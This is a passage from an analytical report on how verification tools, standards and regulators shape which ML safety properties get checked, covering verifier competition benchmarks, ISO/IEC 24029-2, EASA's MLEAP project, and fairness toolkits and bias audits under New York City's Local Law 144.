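Tool builders have considerable influence over the contest. The competing teams vote on which question sets enter the main ("regular") track, and in 2025 they admitted 16 of 25. They also write many of the sets. Of the 22 that Kaulen and colleagues describe, 13 came from groups that build verifiers, including seven from the team behind the winning tool. If verifiers steer their makers toward local robustness, the effect should be visible in this contest.

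The sets' descriptions suggest the following division by type of property, which the contest report does not provide. A few sets could reasonably go elsewhere.

| Type of property | Sets | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness to small pixel changes | 7 | Traffic signs, ViT |
| Robustness to more realistic changes | 3 | Moving cameras, slanted digits, reworded sentences |
| Requirements specific to an application | 7 | Aircraft collision avoidance, power flow, drone stability |
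| A mixture | 2 | Remaining life of aircraft parts |
| Artificial tests of the verifiers | 3 | Logic problems with known answers |
| No description | 3 | |

Local robustness is the largest category, with 10 sets, but application-specific requirements have seven. Teams voted six of the 10 robustness sets and five of the seven application-specific ones into the main track, so the vote did not favour robustness. Several of the sets they left out involved very large or unusual networks, such as an image classifier with 138 million weights, so the difficulty of the network may have mattered more than the kind of property.

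Robustness has a larger lead over application-specific properties when individual questions are counted. The 2026 versions of the same 10 robustness sets contain 2,167 of the 3,618 questions that Ladner and colleagues list, or 60%, while the seven application-specific sets contain 622, or 17%. The scoring gives every set equal weight, so teams gain nothing from the extra questions. The larger number more likely reflects how easy robustness questions are to write, since a short script can turn a collection of labelled pictures into hundreds of them.

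### Properties from aircraft and power grids

Verifiers can check more than robustness. The best example is the oldest set in the contest, which comes from ACAS Xu, a system that advises an aircraft how to avoid a collision. Its networks take five measurements, including the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, and choose one of five pieces of advice, such as a strong left turn or "clear of conflict". Cordeiro and colleagues report that the engineers who designed the software wrote properties for it. Property 3, for example, requires the network not to advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

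A pilot could understand this safety property, and it covers every combination of measurements within the stated ranges, not just those close to a few recorded flights. The contest checks four such properties on all 45 networks and six more on one network each, for 186 checks in all. When researchers first ran these checks, some took days and some never finished. Contestants in 2025 had just under two minutes for each.

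The power-flow questions also express real requirements. They concern whether a network's predictions could break a grid's limits, for example by overloading a transmission line or letting the voltage stray too far. The numbers are less realistic. The proposers set the permitted changes in demand and the tolerated violations by checking how easily a simple attack could break the property, and they acknowledge that the changes do not exactly match physical laws. A grid operator would have to choose other values before relying on the answers.

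Two more sets concern control. In LSNC-ReLU, the verifier works with a Lyapunov function, a quantity similar to energy. If this function always falls as a drone moves, the drone must settle into a stable state. The other set, cersyve, checks safety certificates, which are networks that mark which states of a machine are safe. The verifier must show that the certificate respects the safety limits and that the controller never takes the machine from a safe state to an unsafe one. The proofs in both sets must cover the whole range of states, not just the neighbourhood of an example.

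The networks in the seven application-specific sets take at most 402 numbers as input, and ACAS Xu takes only five. Nine of the 10 robustness sets use networks with at least 784 inputs, usually pixels. The exception is a set about sentences, which a language model has already reduced to 30 numbers each. An engineer can state a requirement in terms of a speed or a voltage, but not in terms of a single pixel in a photograph. This pattern fits better with people choosing the property their inputs allow than with tools influencing that choice.

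Two of the sets suggest a way around the obstacle. The LinearizeNN controller steers an aircraft by camera. Its proposers took it from an earlier paper that had already joined it to a second network, which generates the camera picture from the aircraft's position and heading, so they could write the property in terms of position and heading instead of pixels. The set called cGAN uses a similar generator for pictures of a vehicle ahead. The weakness of this approach is that the proof covers only pictures the generator can produce.

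*Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* (Newcomb, 2026), a broader systematic review of 46 studies published between 2020 and mid-2025, supports the same conclusion as the count. The largest group, 11 studies, dealt with neural network controllers. Five dealt with perception, such as recognising objects in pictures, and another five with policies that software learns by trial and error. The comparison is rough because the review sorts studies by technique and application, not by property, and a study of a controller may still be about robustness. It also left out papers on cybersecurity and anything without peer review, which probably removed a good deal of work on deliberate attacks, where robustness is the main concern. Even so, the findings make it hard to maintain that researchers verify little besides picture classifiers. The review also found that many of the methods had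 been tried only on small benchmarks and not validated in the real world.

### Attempts to widen the range

Alberti and colleagues built CAISAR, a platform that lets people write properties in a richer language and translates them for nine existing verification tools. If VNN-LIB cannot express part of a property, CAISAR automatically builds that part into the network, much as the LinearizeNN team did by hand.

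The researchers tested this on ACAS Xu. Its engineers think in physical units, but the networks receive rescaled numbers, and the usual contest files contain only the rescaled versions. Cordeiro and colleagues call this kind of mismatch the embedding gap. A person who makes a mistake in the conversion may prove the wrong property without noticing. Alberti and colleagues wrote 10 properties in the original units and had CAISAR add the conversion to the network. The verifier PyRAT answered six of the 10 in the usual form but only two in the new form before running out of time. Another verifier, nnenum, went from 10 answers to seven because it crashed on the other three. A third tool reported counterexamples to three properties that should have none.

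Properties about two networks were even harder to verify. In one test, the researchers fed one network's output into another and asked whether the final answer was robust. Two of three verifiers ran out of time after an hour, and the third reported that the property did not hold. In another test, they asked whether two networks always gave nearly the same output, as a developer might after compressing a network to fit a smaller chip. A better language had made this question easy to write, but every verifier ran out of time.

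Vehicle, another language, goes further in connecting a network to the system around it. It can help a developer prove that the whole program is safe if the network has a certain property. It can also turn that property into a goal for training the network. Cordeiro and colleagues note that Vehicle works with far fewer verifiers than CAISAR.

Roy and colleagues describe a second version of VNN-LIB that can refer to several networks and specify the type of number each one uses. It also has precise rules for what every statement means, which version 1.0 lacked. Tools handled most of the new-format questions in the 2026 contest, but the four sets that existed only in the new format, including two on ACAS Xu and one on cruise control, did not win enough votes for the main track. This is some evidence that what tools can already do affects which questions count most, although it comes from four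 sets in the format's first year.

The new format also gives access to the values inside a network. This makes it easier to base a specification on activation patterns, which describe a group of inputs by how the network's internal units respond to them. In the worked example, the margin is positive whenever h1 is greater than 0.5, because h2 can never be negative. That statement covers every input whose two numbers add up to more than 0.5, including (0.9, 0.1) and (4, 7), which are far from the original (0.5, 0.3). The region no longer depends on distance from the original input, but someone still has to establish that all the inputs in it belong to the same class, and for pictures that is as hard as before.

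Activation patterns can also help with data coverage. Newcomb describes a monitor, developed by Cheng in 2021, that records how selected units respond to the training examples. When the network is in use, the monitor warns if a new input produces a response unlike any it recorded. A road-sign classifier trained in Germany might then flag an unfamiliar Chinese sign instead of misreading it without warning. The basic version can raise many false alarms in practice, so Cheng also proposed a more robust one.

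### From academic tools to commercial ones

Most of these verifiers come from universities, and their makers compete for contest places and publications. The tools earn no certification credit and have few customers, which limits what they can show about how commercial incentives influence the choice of properties. They are still a useful baseline because researchers chose local robustness for images without any commercial reward. If a vendor's product also checks local robustness, that alone is not evidence that regulation or sales pressure led the vendor to it.

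The contest gives one example of what an industrial customer wants. Collins Aerospace contributed its questions about the remaining life of aircraft parts hoping to bring verification researchers and the aerospace industry closer together. Besides robustness and the expected range of the estimate, it asked about monotonicity, meaning that the estimate must move in a consistent direction as a measurement changes. The company expects to seek approval for its networks, and it evidently did not consider robustness sufficient. It was unusually well placed to specify other properties because its inputs were sensor readings and its engineers understood the parts.

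MathWorks, which makes the engineering software MATLAB, is the clearest link between the academic tools and the market. It helped pay for the computing in the 2025 contest, and two of the competing verifiers run on MATLAB. The company also offers a verification library for its own deep learning software. The library can check whether a classification stays the same within given limits on the input, estimate the range of a network's outputs, and build a detector for inputs unlike the training data. These functions are generic, as one would expect from a vendor with customers in many industries, but they go beyond local robustness. The detector addresses unfamiliar inputs, which a robustness proof does not cover, and an engineer can compare the estimated output range with a safe range that the customer has to supply.

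The cost of building a verifier may soon matter less to vendors. Ladner and colleagues report that vibecheck, the tool in second place in 2026, took two months to create with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. If competitors can produce a good verifier that quickly, a vendor will need to offer something else, such as a qualification kit or specifications for a particular industry. Which of these sells will depend partly on what assessors ask to see, including under standards such as ISO/IEC 24029, which covers neural network robustness.

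## Robustness in standards and in aviation's approval of machine learning

Numalis, a company with about 23 employees in Montpellier, France, sells a robustness analysis tool called Saimple. The customer supplies a trained neural network and chooses a type of noise, and Saimple calculates how that noise could affect the network's output. It can also highlight the parts of an input that most affected the output, and it generates an audit report automatically.

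Numalis has also helped to write the rules that could make such reports valuable. Its chief executive, Arnault Ioualalen, led ISO/IEC 24029, an international series of standards on the robustness of neural networks. Before the series' main standard appeared, Numalis told customers in its brochure *Saimple* that the EU's AI Act would use the series "to ensure trustworthiness". From 2022 to 2024, the company also handled robustness in MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval), a research project for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Such connections between a toolmaker and rule-making are what one would expect if tools shape rules.

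Numalis's role in the standard may have an innocent explanation. Few people understand how to prove properties of neural networks, many of them work for vendors, and a standards committee needs their help. Numalis could not write the standard alone, since 15 countries supported the project at its launch and experts from national bodies take part in the work. The brochure also explains how to join the committee, which a company trying to keep rivals out would be unlikely to do.

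Numalis's work on MLEAP cannot explain why EASA became interested in robustness. EASA published its first guidance on machine learning in December 2021, five months before MLEAP began, and hired the project's members to find ways of meeting objectives it had already set. Numalis's work could still have influenced which methods EASA came to regard as usable.

### What ISO/IEC 24029-2 asks for

The second part of the series, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), explains how to use formal methods to prove robustness. It requires developers who want to prove that a network still performs well on noisy inputs to state a stability property, which describes how much the output stays the same as the input varies. The criterion for judging this property must define at least the range of inputs, the range of outputs and the expected stability.

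Anyone who uses such a criterion to compare two networks must give both the same task, input range and objective, so a vendor can't make its own network look more stable by testing it on milder noise.

The committee said developers usually prove local properties because they are "easier to specify" than global ones, which cover every possible input. Global properties are practical where each input has its own meaning, as in collision avoidance. The committee's explanation is direct evidence that convenience affects which properties people prove, but this convenience comes from writing the specification and would remain even if every verifier were free and instant.

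The standard is weaker on data. It requires developers to describe the network's domain, the set of inputs it might receive, using clearly defined attributes, but it only recommends that training data be representative of the inputs the network will receive in use. This is understandable in a document about robustness, and the same ISO/IEC committee has published a separate series on data quality, ISO/IEC 5259. But a company could meet the stability requirements without showing that its training images resemble the roads where its cars drive. The next part of the robustness series, a draft on statistical methods, deals with the same property again.

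### EASA's learning-assurance objectives

Aviation's older software rules are of little use for neural networks. In ordinary software, a gap in structural coverage can reveal code that serves no requirement. A neural network performs much the same arithmetic on every input, so a handful of tests can run all of its code. Cofer (2023) pointed out in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* that 100% coverage is too easy to reach with a neural network and would not expose unintended behaviour or missing training data.

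EASA's response is learning assurance, a set of objectives for the data and the training process that developers meet in addition to the usual software objectives. The closing slides of MLEAP (EASA, 2024) quote the relevant objectives, which the table summarises with EASA's codes in brackets.

| Subject | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| Data | Define the operational design domain (DA-03), set requirements for data quality (DA-04), and verify the data against them (DM-07, DM-08) |
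| Generalisation | Give measurable guarantees of performance on new inputs (LM-04), evaluate the network on test data (LM-09), and check the guarantees against the results (LM-14) |
| Stability | Set acceptable levels (LM-02), then analyse the learning algorithm (LM-11) and the trained network (LM-12) |
| Robustness | Set acceptable levels (LM-02), then verify the network in adverse conditions (LM-13) |

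EASA uses "stability" for how a model handles small changes to ordinary inputs and "robustness" for how it handles difficult conditions, such as fog, while ISO tends to call both robustness. A proof of what researchers call local robustness mainly helps meet EASA's objective LM-12. A company with such a proof for every picture in its test set would still have to complete most of the table.

Existing tools also could not satisfy some of the objectives. The MLEAP team working on robustness rated the risk that an objective would be difficult to implement as low for LM-12, medium for LM-13 and high for LM-11, on which it found few scientific results. A developer can test LM-11 by removing some training examples, retraining the network and checking whether its accuracy changes, but this takes a great deal of computing for a large network. EASA evidently did not limit its objectives to properties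 that a vendor could already check. After the project, it planned to clarify LM-11. If the clarified version requires less because developers lacked a method, that would be a modest example of tools influencing a rule.

Regulators also influence researchers. Ducoffe and Povéda (2024) studied the stability of networks used in place of other aircraft calculations, and cited EASA's guidance among the documents that advocate formal methods as a means of compliance. Such guidance gives researchers a reason to work on provable properties, whether or not a vendor helped write it.

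### ForMuLA and the life of a bearing

EASA and Collins Aerospace jointly tested formal methods in ForMuLA (Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance), a study published in April 2023. Their example was a network that estimates how much longer the mechanical bearings in airborne equipment will last. Ground crews use the estimate to plan maintenance. Collins's questions in the annual contest for verifiers concern the same network.

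The network outputs a number instead of a category, so its output can change a little without anything being wrong. Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, gives a definition of stability for networks of this kind. For an original input X, the engineer sets a lower limit l and an upper limit u on each output. For a changed input Z, the verifier then considers

g(Z; X) = max over all outputs i of max(fᵢ(Z) − uᵢ(X), lᵢ(X) − fᵢ(Z)).

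The network is stable at X if g is zero or less for every permitted Z. Suppose the network estimates 100 hours of remaining life and the engineer accepts any estimate from 90 to 110. If a small error in one sensor could push the estimate to 111, g would be 1 and the network would not be stable at X.

Collins and EASA examined stability, robustness and monotonicity. *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2023) explains how Collins proved properties of the same network. The researchers applied monotonicity to a sequence of readings over time rather than to a single reading, because a bearing's wear shows in how the readings change. Ideally the properties would hold for all inputs, but the researchers reduced them to local properties around the points in the test data, which existing verifiers could handle. They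 also combined a fast, approximate form of proof with simulations that searched for counterexamples.

After this reduction, the proofs cover only the neighbourhoods of the test points, so their value again depends on how well those points represent the bearings in service. Kirov and colleagues left measuring how closely the local checks approximate the global properties for future work. EASA concluded that the tools needed further development to handle larger networks and inputs made up of many separate numbers.

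Collins had a commercial interest too. According to Cofer's slides, one of the study's goals was "Influence", meaning that Collins wanted to propose formal methods as a means of meeting EASA's objectives and to position itself as a technology leader. However, Collins makes aircraft equipment and would profit from getting its networks approved, whichever verifier it used. Its choice of monotonicity also shows that its engineers started from how the machine behaves. EASA stated that the report recommends no particular method or tool.

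Another Collins project shows how useful a verifier can be when engineers can specify the right behaviour. Cofer and two colleagues used a verifier called Marabou to analyse a collision-avoidance network from Boeing. They confirmed that the aircraft always turned away from another one flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, but found that it did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. A robustness proof could not have exposed that fault, because the network might consistently give the wrong advice.

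### MLEAP's uneven toolbox

MLEAP had a budget of €1.475 million and divided the hardest objectives among three organisations. LNE, France's national testing laboratory, was responsible for data, Airbus Protect for generalisation, and Numalis for robustness and stability. The team installed Saimple on the project's server for the experiments.

The project could choose between three families of methods for stability and robustness. Empirical methods include field trials and depend on human judgement. Statistical methods measure performance on test data, and formal methods provide proofs. The *MLEAP* final report (Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues, 2024) compares how well each family suits different properties.

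| Property | Empirical | Statistical | Formal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of the learning algorithm | Unsuitable | Suitable | Unsuitable |
| Stability of the trained network | Limited confidence | Suitable | Suitable |
| Robustness in unusual cases | Only for specific catastrophic scenarios | Suitable | Combined with statistical methods |
| Reachability (whether a system can enter a given state) | Unsuitable | Unsuitable | Suitable |

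Numalis sells formal analysis, which makes its verdicts against formal methods more credible. The experiments also gave mixed results. One network, which detected craters in photographs, was more than 95% accurate. When the team allowed every pixel to change by one brightness step, the more precise of two proof techniques proved the network stable for 1,212 of 1,312 pictures (92%). With two steps, it succeeded for only 157 (12%). The team did not know whether the network was that fragile or the technique was too imprecise.

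LNE had far fewer dedicated tools to draw on. Halfway through the project, EASA's *MLEAP Stakeholders Day #2* (2023) reported "almost no dedicated tools" for checking whether data are complete and representative. At the end, the consortium still wrote that these questions "often go unaddressed". LNE examined more than 60 methods and selected about 20 to test. It identified more than 15 factors that affect data quality, from the network's design to the way people label examples. Belkacem and colleagues concluded that none of the tested methods could isolate even a subset of these factors, and that experts needed to interpret every method's results carefully.

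MLEAP calls a data set complete if it covers the whole operational design domain well enough, and representative if its main characteristics occur about as often as they do in real use. These goals can conflict. Suppose 1% of landings take place in snow. A representative set of 10,000 landing pictures contains 100 with snow, which may be too few to learn from. Adding 900 more snow pictures improves coverage of snow but raises its share of the set to about 9%. A tool can count the pictures, but someone has to decide which goal matters more.

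The team found a similar conflict when it added altered pictures to Airbus's collection of aircraft damage images. One technique suggested that the enlarged set was more complete but less representative. Another, which recorded how the network's internal units responded, suggested that the network had learned nothing from the extra pictures. LNE also tried four ways of turning speech recordings into numbers to compare their content, but none captured the meaning.

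To assess generalisation, Airbus Protect tested formulas that set an upper limit on how much worse a network can perform on new inputs than on its training data. Some of the limits were tight enough to be useful for small networks with plenty of data, but they were too loose to give real assurance for deep networks. EASA concluded that guaranteeing generalisation was still a challenge.

### What the missing data did

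Two of the project's systems show why the weaker part of the toolbox matters. Airbus wanted a network that could find dents and lightning strikes on aircraft surfaces with 95% accuracy. The network achieved about 62% on dents and 41% on lightning strikes. The training set contained 3,659 pictures of dents but only 28 of lightning strikes, and the project attributed the shortfall to a lack of data. Saimple's analysis showed that the network's detection of a dent in one picture was correct and stable, which was possibly useful but had no bearing on the main problem.

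The other system, an Airbus model, turned air traffic controllers' instructions into text. It performed excellently on Airbus's own recordings but poorly on public ones. The project suggested that the model had fitted too closely to its training data, which came from a few French airports. Ordinary testing on someone else's data revealed the weakness, as it had for the German classifiers that did worse on Chinese signs.

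There is also evidence that stability analysis can help developers find labeling errors in their data. While examining a network that classified heartbeats, the team traced unusual stability results to a mislabeled example. It recommended measuring stability at every training example, checking the labels of the outliers and correcting any errors. In terms of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, work on the measured task made part of the unmeasured one easier. But stability analysis starts from examples the developer already has, so it cannot examine situations missing from the data, such as a lightning strike that nobody photographed.

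### Missing tools or a harder problem

Some findings suggest that better tools would help. LNE found fewer than 10 works that explicitly linked the factors behind data quality to completeness or representativeness. Most methods were not ready to use, and researchers had developed many of them for other purposes. LNE dismissed only a few methods after testing and called the overall results encouraging. Researchers had spent years on verifiers by then, so it would be surprising if two years of work on data had produced equally good tools.

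But completeness is also inherently harder to judge than stability. A verifier checking stability only has to compare each changed picture with the original, whereas a developer judging completeness has to describe everything the system might encounter and then look for what is missing.

The number of possible inputs also affects whether developers can show that their data is complete. A speech system that must handle three accents, four noise levels and two speaking speeds has 24 combinations to cover. A program can count the recordings of each and list those with too few. LNE tested a method of this kind and found that it worked best with few attributes and that its results depended on the minimum the user set. For the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, the training data came from official tables with about 600 million possible entries, so the team could treat them as complete from the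 start, whereas nobody can list every possible photograph of a damaged aircraft.

Robustness becomes hard to demonstrate under the same conditions. Formal methods worked for tiny changes to every pixel, but to prove anything about solar flares in the crater pictures, the team first needed a mathematical model of a flare. For speech, the team found that testing against a specific distortion, such as a change of speed, was not enough. It needed more recordings and more human judgement, much as LNE did. Robustness therefore looks easier to demonstrate than data quality partly because the comparison is between a narrow version of robustness and a broad version of data quality.

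Data completeness is probably a harder problem, made worse by the lack of tools. In its plans after MLEAP, EASA directed further research primarily at data and generalisation, so it does not seem to have lost interest in the properties that lack good tools.

Relevance, a less prominent property, fits the idea of a tool influencing the rules better than robustness does. It describes how much each part of an input contributes to the network's answer. Saimple displayed it as a coloured mask, 24029-2 included it while Ioualalen led the series, and MLEAP recommended it for finding biased networks. EASA then listed it among the topics to explore. This sequence suggests that the tool may have influenced the rules, but many researchers outside Numalis study which inputs most affect a network's answers, and EASA promised only to explore the idea.

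### Simple inputs and intended behaviour

Collins has proposed using proof to deal with generalisation directly, at least for networks with a few well-defined inputs. One method Cofer lists is to analyse how steeply a network's output can change between training examples. Suppose a network has one input, the training examples are 0.1 apart, and the output never changes more than twice as fast as the input. Every input is then within 0.05 of an example, so the output can differ from its value at that example by at most 0.1. If the correct answer also changes no more than twice as fast as the input, and the network is wrong by at most 0.05 at the examples, its error cannot exceed 0.05 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.25.

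This calculation applies to all inputs in the range, including those the network has never seen, but the number of examples it needs grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With 21 values for each of five inputs, a complete grid has about 4.1 million points, which is manageable. A small colour picture of 30 by 30 pixels has 2,700 inputs, and even two values for each would give 2 to the power of 2,700 points. Cofer thought simple networks could meet the objectives for highly critical functions, but complex ones, such as those that process images, could not yet. He suggested describing pictures by the scene they show, such as the weather and the position of other aircraft, so that developers could measure how many kinds of scene their data cover.

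Another approach, the Overarching Properties, replaces a long list of objectives with three general ones. The developer must show that the defined behaviour is what people need (intent), that the system behaves as defined (correctness), and that anything else in it does no unacceptable harm (innocuity). In a 2026 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Paul, Prince and colleagues, mostly from GE Aerospace, apply this approach to machine learning. Their example is a system that uses AI to help align an aircraft with a runway.

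Under this approach, a team would have to say at which airports and in what weather the alignment system should work before deciding what to prove about it. A robustness proof would count only as far as it supported one of the three properties. This would make it harder to present whatever a tool can produce as the whole case for safety. But the approach doesn't supply the missing data tools, and it requires more judgement from the assessor, who can no longer rely on a checklist. A team could still build most of its argument from the evidence that is easiest to obtain.

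### Where the rules stood in late 2026

In late 2026, EASA's learning-assurance objectives were still non-binding guidance. To turn them into rules, EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that follow the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements cover accuracy and robustness, as well as training data, which must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as complete as possible for their purpose. Unmanned Airspace reported that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the general framework to each area of aviation. In September, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) described the agency as moving toward such requirements. EASA's rulemaking timetable runs to the end of 2027.

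The industry standard that would show developers how to comply has been delayed repeatedly. SAE International in the United States and its European counterpart EUROCAE are writing it together, as ARP6983 and ED-324. EASA's slides from July 2024 gave a date of early 2025. EUROCAE opened a draft for comment in August 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025), and that month SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming for June 2026. The target is now 31 December 2026, and supporting documents with use cases will follow in 2027 (EUROCAE, *WG-114*).

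Cofer's 2023 outline of the standard lists data completeness and representativeness, generalisation, stability and robustness. It includes the last three in showing that a network has no unintended behaviour, which structural coverage can no longer demonstrate.

Car makers already have ISO/PAS 8800, a document on safety and AI in road vehicles. ISO released it in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, which needs less agreement than a full international standard. It covers robustness and generalisation, and gives the data set its own requirements, safety analysis and life cycle.

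| Document | Status in late 2026 | Data | Generalisation | Stability or robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Published in 2023 | Recommended only | Not its subject | Main subject |
| EASA's learning-assurance guidance | Second issue published in 2024, rules in preparation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

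The documents that cover whole systems thus name the properties for which tools are scarce, and only the specialised robustness standard focuses on the property that Numalis's product checks. The remaining way tools could influence which properties developers demonstrate is through how much evidence assessors accept for each. A developer can support a claim about stability by counting proved cases, while a claim that data are complete may rest on an expert's opinion. Until ED-324 is finished and companies have used it, nobody can compare how strictly assessors treat the two kinds of claim.

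## Fairness toolkits and bias audits of hiring software

New York City has required employers to publish audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. Aviation's rules for machine learning are unfinished, but this law has already produced evidence that outsiders can examine. Researchers have also watched developers use the software that calculates such evidence. The safety property here is that a hiring tool does not select one group of applicants much less often than another. The harm is discrimination rather than a crash, but the property is just as testable.

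A fairness toolkit is a code library for comparing a model's outputs across groups of people. The developer supplies the model's decisions, the true outcomes if known, and each person's sex, race or other characteristic. The toolkit then calculates statistics such as the share of each group that the model selected, or the model's error rate for each group. *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2022) describes two popular free toolkits. IBM's AI Fairness 360 (AIF360) offers more than 70 metrics and nine algorithms for reducing differences between groups. Fairlearn, which Microsoft started and volunteers now maintain, also includes guides on when to use which metric.

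### What the New York law measures

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers automated tools that employers use to hire or promote people. An independent auditor must test the tool for bias within the year before its use. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law on July 5, 2023.

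The main statistic is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate (the share of its applicants that the tool moved forward) divided by the selection rate of the group with the highest rate. The auditor calculates it for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. Suppose a tool selects 60 of 200 men (30%) and 40 of 200 women (20%). The impact ratio for women is 0.20/0.30, or 0.67. US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a convention known as the four-fifths rule. The tool would have had to select 48 women to reach 0.8.

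Local Law 144 adopted the federal formula without the threshold, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.67 has complied and may keep using the tool without further justification. Under federal law, a low ratio starts an inquiry. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) explains that the employer must then justify the tool further, usually with evidence that it measures something the job requires.

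Without that step, nobody has to show that the tool can identify good employees. A lottery would have an impact ratio close to 1. So would a tool that chose 60 men by ability and 60 women at random, even though it would reject many capable women in favor of less capable ones.

The audit also leaves out age, disability and religion, and auditors may omit any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Cen and Alur (2024) add in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules do not specify whether the audit should cover the tool alone or the whole decision process around it.

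Many tools give each applicant a score instead of a yes or no. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. Before enforcement began, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) at the audit company Holistic AI argued in *Local Law 144* that this measure cannot reliably detect bias. For example, if 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1, even if the 20 highest scores all belong to men. An employer that interviews only the top 20 would then interview no women.

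### Watching developers use the toolkits

Deng and colleagues studied 11 practitioners who had encountered fairness problems at work but had never used a toolkit. Each first built a model to predict which students in Portuguese schools would need extra tutoring. Then, in an hour-long interview, they explored both toolkits while thinking aloud and tried to apply one.

Seven of the 11 had treated the task as regression, which means predicting a number such as a grade. The toolkits gave better support for classification, which sorts cases into categories, and five of the seven switched to it. One said this made Fairlearn's example easier to follow. The switch can matter to a school with few tutors because, unlike a predicted grade, a label of "pass" or "fail" doesn't show whether a pupil will fail narrowly or is far behind.

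This is direct evidence that a tool can change the question developers ask, and it comes from working practitioners rather than researchers writing contest problems. However, no real pupils depended on their choices, and the interview's time limit encouraged shortcuts, though participants said they would also be short of time at work. In an accompanying survey, 14 of 24 respondents said they would look for the fastest solution to a fairness problem.

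Most participants copied code from the toolkits' examples, and only one tried to reason through what a particular metric would imply. But the toolkits did not cause all of their mistakes. Seven participants tried to make the model fair by deleting characteristics such as sex, which often fails because other data can stand in for them. A toolkit could have helped by showing them that the gap between boys and girls remained.

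*Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues, 2023) came closer to testing for crowding out. The researchers interviewed 30 practitioners, 20 of whom already knew one of the two toolkits. The other 10 planned a model to predict which patients would return to hospital, took a tutorial on a toolkit, and then planned a similar model to predict patients' use of medical services. The researchers compared what these newcomers considered before and after the tutorial, and compared the newcomers with the experienced users.

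Before the tutorial, the newcomers did not readily think about fairness. Afterwards, they discussed which groups the model might treat unfairly and how to weigh fairness against accuracy. The researchers also asked about harms that no fairness metric covers, such as intrusive data collection or a model that nobody should build. They found no evidence that the toolkits made practitioners think about these harms more or less.

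That result is only weak evidence against crowding out, because ten people planning an imaginary hospital model do not have to give up one task to do another, as they would under a real deadline. The gain in awareness is also uncertain, because every newcomer had answered the interviewers' questions about harms before the second task. Several said this discussion had helped them more than the toolkit had.

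Balayn and colleagues found clearer signs of participants reading too much into the toolkits. Six of the 10 newcomers to fairness work, four of the nine people with some experience and two of the 11 with a lot either applied every available metric without asking what it meant or declared a model satisfactory once certain numbers looked good. One experienced participant said that for many companies fairness is "just a small checkbox", but another thought people learned from the variety of metrics that fairness is difficult.

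Contact with other people seems to have mattered more than the choice of toolkit. All 10 participants who had worked closely with researchers or interdisciplinary teams chose metrics to suit the case. In *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2022) analysed 27 AI ethics toolkits, including written guides as well as code, and found that they offer little help in making such contacts. Most toolkits presented ethics as technical work for individual technical staff, even when they recommended involving a wider range of people. The researchers studied only the toolkits' contents, so their findings don't show whether developers share this narrow focus.

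Developers may also have little reason to use a toolkit unless someone wants the results. In Deng and colleagues' survey, 22 of 24 respondents said stakeholder demand was important in deciding whether to test for fairness. Local Law 144 was supposed to create such demand.

### Why so few audits appeared

In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each, as a determined job seeker might. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that the students found 18 bias audits and 13 notices to candidates, and that only 11 employers had published both.

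These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. The law applies only if a tool replaces human judgement or "substantially" assists it, which means that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two companies can therefore use the same product in slightly different ways, and only one of them needs an audit. Each company decides for itself whether the law applies. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said it did not apply to them.

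Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners, including auditors, in the second half of 2023. They concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition until most companies considered their tools exempt. Some of the researchers had commented on the draft rules on behalf of civil society groups, so they were not neutral about the definition. The researchers also found that the law places its duties on employers even though vendors build most of the tools, and that auditors struggled to get data from either.

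Publishing an audit also carries a legal risk. A published ratio below 0.8 could become evidence in a discrimination case, which could cost far more than the city's maximum fine of $1,500 a day for a violation, or $547,500 a year. Auditors told the researchers that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also identified an employer that had removed an audit with ratios below 0.8 in two categories, but could not establish why.

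Only nine of the 386 published ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, yet auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. If the ratios and the auditors' claim are both accurate, employers with bad results were less likely to publish them.

### What the published audits contain

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) gathered every audit they could find up to November 2024. Their 44 reports contained 116 audits, each covering one tool and type of job. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This conflicts less than it seems to with the earlier figure of nine in 386, which counts individual ratios rather than audits. The 13 distinct reports in the earlier study averaged about 30 ratios each, so even rare low ratios could appear in many of them.

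Missing information makes both figures unreliable. Applicants often decline to state their race or sex, and 83% of the audits lacked such data for some of them. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If x applicants have not stated their group, the selection rate for group a lies between

selected(a) / (applied(a) + x) and (selected(a) + x) / (applied(a) + x).

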